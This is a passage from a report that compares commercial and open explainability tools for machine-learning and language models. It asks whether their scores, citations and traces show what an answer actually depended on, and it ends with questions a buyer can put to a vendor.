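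IBM's Watson OpenScale offers SHAP or LIME, along with a search for changes that would lead to a different outcome. Customers choose the number of altered copies and the background data for SHAP, according to *Configuring explainability in Watson OpenScale*, and both can change the scores. According to *Explaining transactions*, the product shows each feature's influence as a percentage, plus another percentage for confidence in the analysis. A buyer should ask what experiment the confidence percentage is based on.

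### Services that have closed or changed

Amazon and Google are phasing out two of these four services. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can still use it, but Amazon plans no new features. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027.

Both companies direct customers to the free SHAP library, and Google also suggests LIME. Clarify already used SHAP, so its customers lose the hosted service but can still use the same method. For language models, AWS recommends its Bedrock evaluation tools, which test the quality of outputs but don't attribute them to anything.

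Microsoft's documentation for its dashboard gives no closing date, but the company has withdrawn older explanation features. Replying to Smith (2025) in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, a Microsoft moderator confirmed that the company had removed the explanations tab for automatically built models in March 2025. *Azure ML*, a help page from the software company Board, reports that Microsoft stopped supporting version 1 of its developer kit on 30 June 2026. That version included the explanation package described in Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)*.

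IBM still offers OpenScale as a separate product. IBM's *Watson OpenScale* explains that it is also available as part of watsonx.governance. However, support for one older release of the platform OpenScale runs on was due to end on 31 July 2025.

These dates matter to an auditor. Suppose a lender used Google's service to explain a refusal in 2026 and the applicant contests the refusal in 2028, when the service will no longer be available. The lender can recompute the scores with a free library only if it has kept the model, the applicant's row of data, the settings and the baseline, because a saved list of scores doesn't contain any of these.

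### Scores that check only the text

Tools for language-model applications often include an automatic judge. One example, Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, uses a language model to check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. It returns "yes" or "no" and lists which statements the passages support.

IBM sells a similar check under the name "faithfulness". The score in IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric* measures how well the answer is grounded in the supplied context, which isn't what researchers mean by "faithfulness". The software takes a question, a context and an answer, all as text, and doesn't rerun the model that wrote the answer, so it would score the assistant's "No" the same way if an employee had typed it.

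An explanation tool that accepts a finished answer from any source and never calls the model that produced it can't measure what that answer depended on.

Scores with the same name may not be comparable, even as measures of support. IBM's *Faithfulness Metric* lists four ways to compute the score in IBM's Python software, including a sentence-similarity model and a language-model judge. Two departments that both report a faithfulness of 0.8 may therefore have measured different things. IBM's hosted version can also identify the context sentences that contributed most to the output, but only when it calculates the score with IBM's fine-tuned models.

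Some vendors use these scores to infer whether an answer depended on the retrieved documents. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* takes a correct answer with low faithfulness as a sign that the model used its training data instead of the documents. That is a reasonable suspicion, although the checker may also have missed a paraphrase. It would be less reasonable to infer from a high score that the model used the documents, because an assistant that answered "No" from memory would also score high if P2 happened to agree.

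### Citations from the model service

Anthropic includes a citation feature in the service through which companies rent its Claude models. As Anthropic's *Citations* explains, the process has three steps:

1. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, unless the customer has already divided them into blocks.
2. The model writes its answer and adds citations in a fixed format.
3. Software converts each citation into the quoted text and its location in the document.

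Anthropic states that the feature won't cite a document or location that the customer didn't supply, so a reader can be sure that the quoted sentence was in the prompt. Whether the sentence supports the claim still depends on the model's judgement. Anthropic also reports that the feature had higher recall and precision in its tests than asking for citations in the prompt. Recall is the share of needed citations that an answer includes, and precision is the share of its citations that are right.

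Neither figure would show whether the answer depended on the cited passage, because none of the three steps removes a passage and runs the model again. The earlier value-substitution tests found many citations attached to answers from memory, but they covered only open models of at most 14 billion parameters, so we can't assume the same rates for Claude.

Customers can also give each document a title and a field of background information, which the model processes but can't cite. Suppose the insurer wrote "limit raised to 60 days from June" in that field and left the old text in P2. The assistant might answer "Yes" because of the note, but the closest sentence it could cite would be the old one, which contradicts that answer. Anthropic also warns that the model may produce few or no citations when asked only for structured data.

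### Reasoning summaries and traces

The newest commercial models show summaries of their reasoning, and a summary can omit an influence, as the reasoning itself can. If the summary doesn't mention the neighbour's remark, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the remark may be missing only from the summary. The insurer also can't use a summary to find the commitment boundary.

Tracing products record the steps of a run. Seekr, which sells a platform for training models and running agents, offers a view of every step an agent takes, from its reasoning to its tool calls. Seeing what was present at each step can be enough to find the error in a chain of tool calls, as when a policy lookup returns last year's document. But if the model service supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the trace can't include the full reasoning.

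### Seekr's attribution tools

Seekr also sells two tools meant to come closer to showing what a response depends on. The first, called context attribution, scores how much each source influenced each statement in the response. The sources include passages from a document store, web search results, tool outputs and the conversation. Users start it by clicking a button under a response, and Seekr says the results take 5 to 15 seconds.

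The way a tool calculates an influence score determines whether the score measures dependence. If the tool removes a source, generates the response again and measures the change, it is running the right kind of experiment to measure dependence. If it only compares the wording of the source with that of the response, the score is closer to a measure of support. A buyer should ask which method the tool uses and test how it scores duplicates such as P2 and P4.

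Seekr also lets customers submit a context, a question and a response as plain text, including responses generated outside its platform. A buyer whose assistant runs on another company's model needs to know which model, if any, Seekr uses to calculate the scores. A different model might depend on P4 where the assistant depended on P2, or might have learned the limit in training when the assistant's model hadn't.

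Seekr's *Explainability* also describes a second tool, which traces a response to training examples. It returns question-and-answer pairs from the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to one customer's needs. Seekr labels each pair's influence as high, medium or low.

The tool covers a small part of what a model has learned. Seekr limits it to models that customers fine-tuned on its platform after 22 September 2025, and excludes those trained on people's preferences or by reinforcement learning. If a customer fine-tunes a model more than once, the results include examples only from the latest round. Suppose the insurer trained its assistant on policy questions in January and on polite phrasing in June. A trace of the June model's "No" would list only examples about phrasing, even if the assistant had learned the 30-day limit in January. It would never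 list the home policies in the original model's training data.

IBM's *Unreliable source attribution risk for AI* warns that attributions to training data may be wrong because current techniques are approximations. The choice of examples to display is another source of error. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) found that common ways of choosing them often did worse than picking at random.

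### The products against the four questions

The next table compares the tools and also includes IBM's free research toolkit, ICX360. "Dependence" means that the tool changes something and measures the effect, though its scores may still be inaccurate. The last column covers tests of whether the explanations match the model's behaviour.

| Tool | Inputs | Retrieved sources | Intermediate computation | Settling on the answer | Faithfulness test |
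|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Clarify | Dependence | No | No | No | None in the product overview |
| Vertex Explainable AI | Dependence | No | No | No | None in the product overview |
| Microsoft's dashboard | Dependence, measured on an imitation | No | No | No | None in the product overview |
| Watson OpenScale | Dependence | No | No | No | None in the configuration guide |
| IBM's "faithfulness" score | No | Support | No | No | None in the metric's description |
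| Databricks' judge | No | Support | No | No | Not applicable, as it judges only the text |
| Anthropic's citations | No | Presence, and support as judged by the model | No | No | None in the feature's guide |
| Reasoning summaries | Only what the summary mentions | Only what the summary mentions | No | No | Ask the vendor |
| Agent traces | Presence | Presence | Tool calls, but not activations | No | Not applicable, as they only record |
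| Seekr's context attribution | Influence scores for the conversation | Influence scores (ask how the tool calculates them) | No | No | Ask the vendor |
| ICX360 | Dependence | Dependence | No | No | Yes |

Seekr's training-data tool isn't in the table because it addresses origin, which is a separate question.

Most of these tools would flag no problem with the refused claim. The citation feature would quote the 30-day limit from P2. A judge would confirm that P2 supports the answer, and IBM's score would probably be high. All three results would be the same if the assistant had answered from memory.

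They would also all miss P5, the inspection exception, because they compare the answer only with the passages in the prompt. A trace could reveal the omission if the insurer had logged the rejected candidates, so tracing might be the most useful tool for this customer even though it measures the least. A tool that measures dependence on sources, such as ICX360, could show whether "No" came from the two passages with the limit, but it wouldn't check for passages missing from the prompt.

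None of the tools would show whether the model compared 40 with 30. The insurer could find out without any product, by varying the length of the absence.

### Access and cost

Closed models are the usual explanation for the gap between research and products. In *LLM explainability* (2024), Randy D, an Amazon employee writing in a personal capacity, noted that most tools for explaining language models need the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues compared seven toolkits and found that only SHAP and their own ICX360 could work through an API, which lets software send requests to a hosted model. A customer who rents a closed model can't compute gradients or draw an attribution graph.

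Few products test an answer by removing a passage and asking again, probably because of the cost. Closed parameters don't explain it, since the test requires only text. Four passages give 16 combinations, and running each ten times takes 160 calls. If a call costs one cent and the assistant answers a million questions a year, the answers cost $10,000 and explaining all of them costs $1.6 million. Citations are almost free, since Anthropic charges for a slightly longer input and doesn't count the quoted text as output.

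The cost is much less of an obstacle if the insurer explains only the answers that customers dispute. If they dispute 1% of answers, the insurer would pay $16,000 for 10,000 explanations. A button that produces an explanation on request, like Seekr's, therefore makes more sense than explaining every answer.

### What buyers ask for

Vendors may also have little reason to offer more, because many buyers don't ask for it. The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that companies can usually explain AI decisions as well as people explain their own. When a lender refuses a mortgage, US credit law entitles the applicant to the main reasons, but not to an account of how the lender weighed every factor, which a human loan officer couldn't give either.

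This is a fair argument against demanding an attribution graph for every refusal, but it doesn't show that the cheaper products are enough. A company that gives the main reasons for a decision is claiming that the decision depended on them. Debevoise also warns that a language model's own account of its reasons will almost certainly be inaccurate. A company that wants to state the main reasons truthfully therefore has to test whether the decision depended on them.

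Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Feature attribution, the scoring of inputs, was the most common type, used by 70.6%. They could give several reasons for choosing a method:

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
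| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
| Didn't know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Didn't evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Wanted explanations for regulatory compliance | 8.8% |

If these answers are typical, a vendor gains more from good documentation than from publishing a faithfulness test. But the sample has only 34 people, so each one counts for about three percentage points. Even if they had been chosen at random, the 44.1% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

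Most of them were also satisfied, with 44.1% saying the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% saying moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both are good reasons for caution, but the answers are still some evidence that imperfect tools help with jobs like debugging, where a wrong lead does little harm.

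### No agreed test

Moshkovitz and colleagues explain that researchers have proposed several tests of faithfulness that measure different things, and that a method can pass some and fail others. Even if a buyer asked for proof of faithfulness, a vendor could publish only the results of the tests its product passed.

Research has concentrated on proposing new methods rather than solving this problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 11% included user studies, 11% formally defined what explanations should achieve, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The field therefore lacks tests less than it lacks agreement on what they should measure and whether passing them helps anyone.

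These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and say that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work. The survey doesn't establish this, since a lack of time or suitable software could also explain why only 35.3% used quantitative metrics.

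### Signs of progress

Free software can now test how a model's output depends on its input without access to the model's parameters, which is the clearest sign that the gap is narrowing. ICX360 works with models on servers that use OpenAI's request format, and it includes a program that checks its scores by altering the highest-ranked parts of a prompt and measuring the effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that ICX360's main scoring method gave more faithful explanations than the available alternatives, including models' explanations of their own answers. An insurer with a programmer could use ICX360 instead of waiting for a vendor.

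Tracing answers to training data is also getting faster. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes approximations that run over 20 times faster than gradient-based methods. They remain competitive when the training data closely resembles the questions being tested, as may often be the case with a model fine-tuned on one company's documents.

*Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a technical paper that the trade publication Risk.net published in September, discusses how to locate the mechanisms inside language models. It is a sign of demand from the finance industry, which has to justify its models to regulators, but it isn't a product. To use such methods, a bank would need access to a model's activations, so it would have to run an open model or persuade a vendor to provide that access.

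### Questions to put to a vendor

A buyer can learn a lot from a short list of questions, especially if the vendor has to demonstrate the answers on the buyer's own cases:

1. **What does the tool change, and which model does it run again?** If it changes nothing, it can show presence or support at most.
2. **What does it return for an answer that an employee wrote?** If it reports normal influence scores, they can't describe how that answer came about.
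3. **Can it recognise an answer from memory?** The buyer should bring some examples, found by changing a fact in the passages and asking again.
4. **What happens when two passages state the same fact in different words?** A tool that gives both a score near zero would tell the insurer that neither P2 nor P4 mattered.
5. **Which parts of the prompt can't the tool score or cite?** Hidden instructions, document titles and earlier messages can all affect an answer.
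6. **What replaces the parts it removes, and can the customer choose?** This applies to the baseline for a table as well as to deleted text.
7. **How often do its predictions fail?** The vendor should give an error rate for changes that played no part in producing the explanation, and say which models it tested.
8. **Have users caught more wrong answers with the tool than without it?** Satisfaction ratings don't answer this.
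9. **How many model calls does an explanation take, and who pays for them?**
10. **What can the customer export if the service closes?** The export should include the settings and the baseline, so that someone else can recompute the scores.
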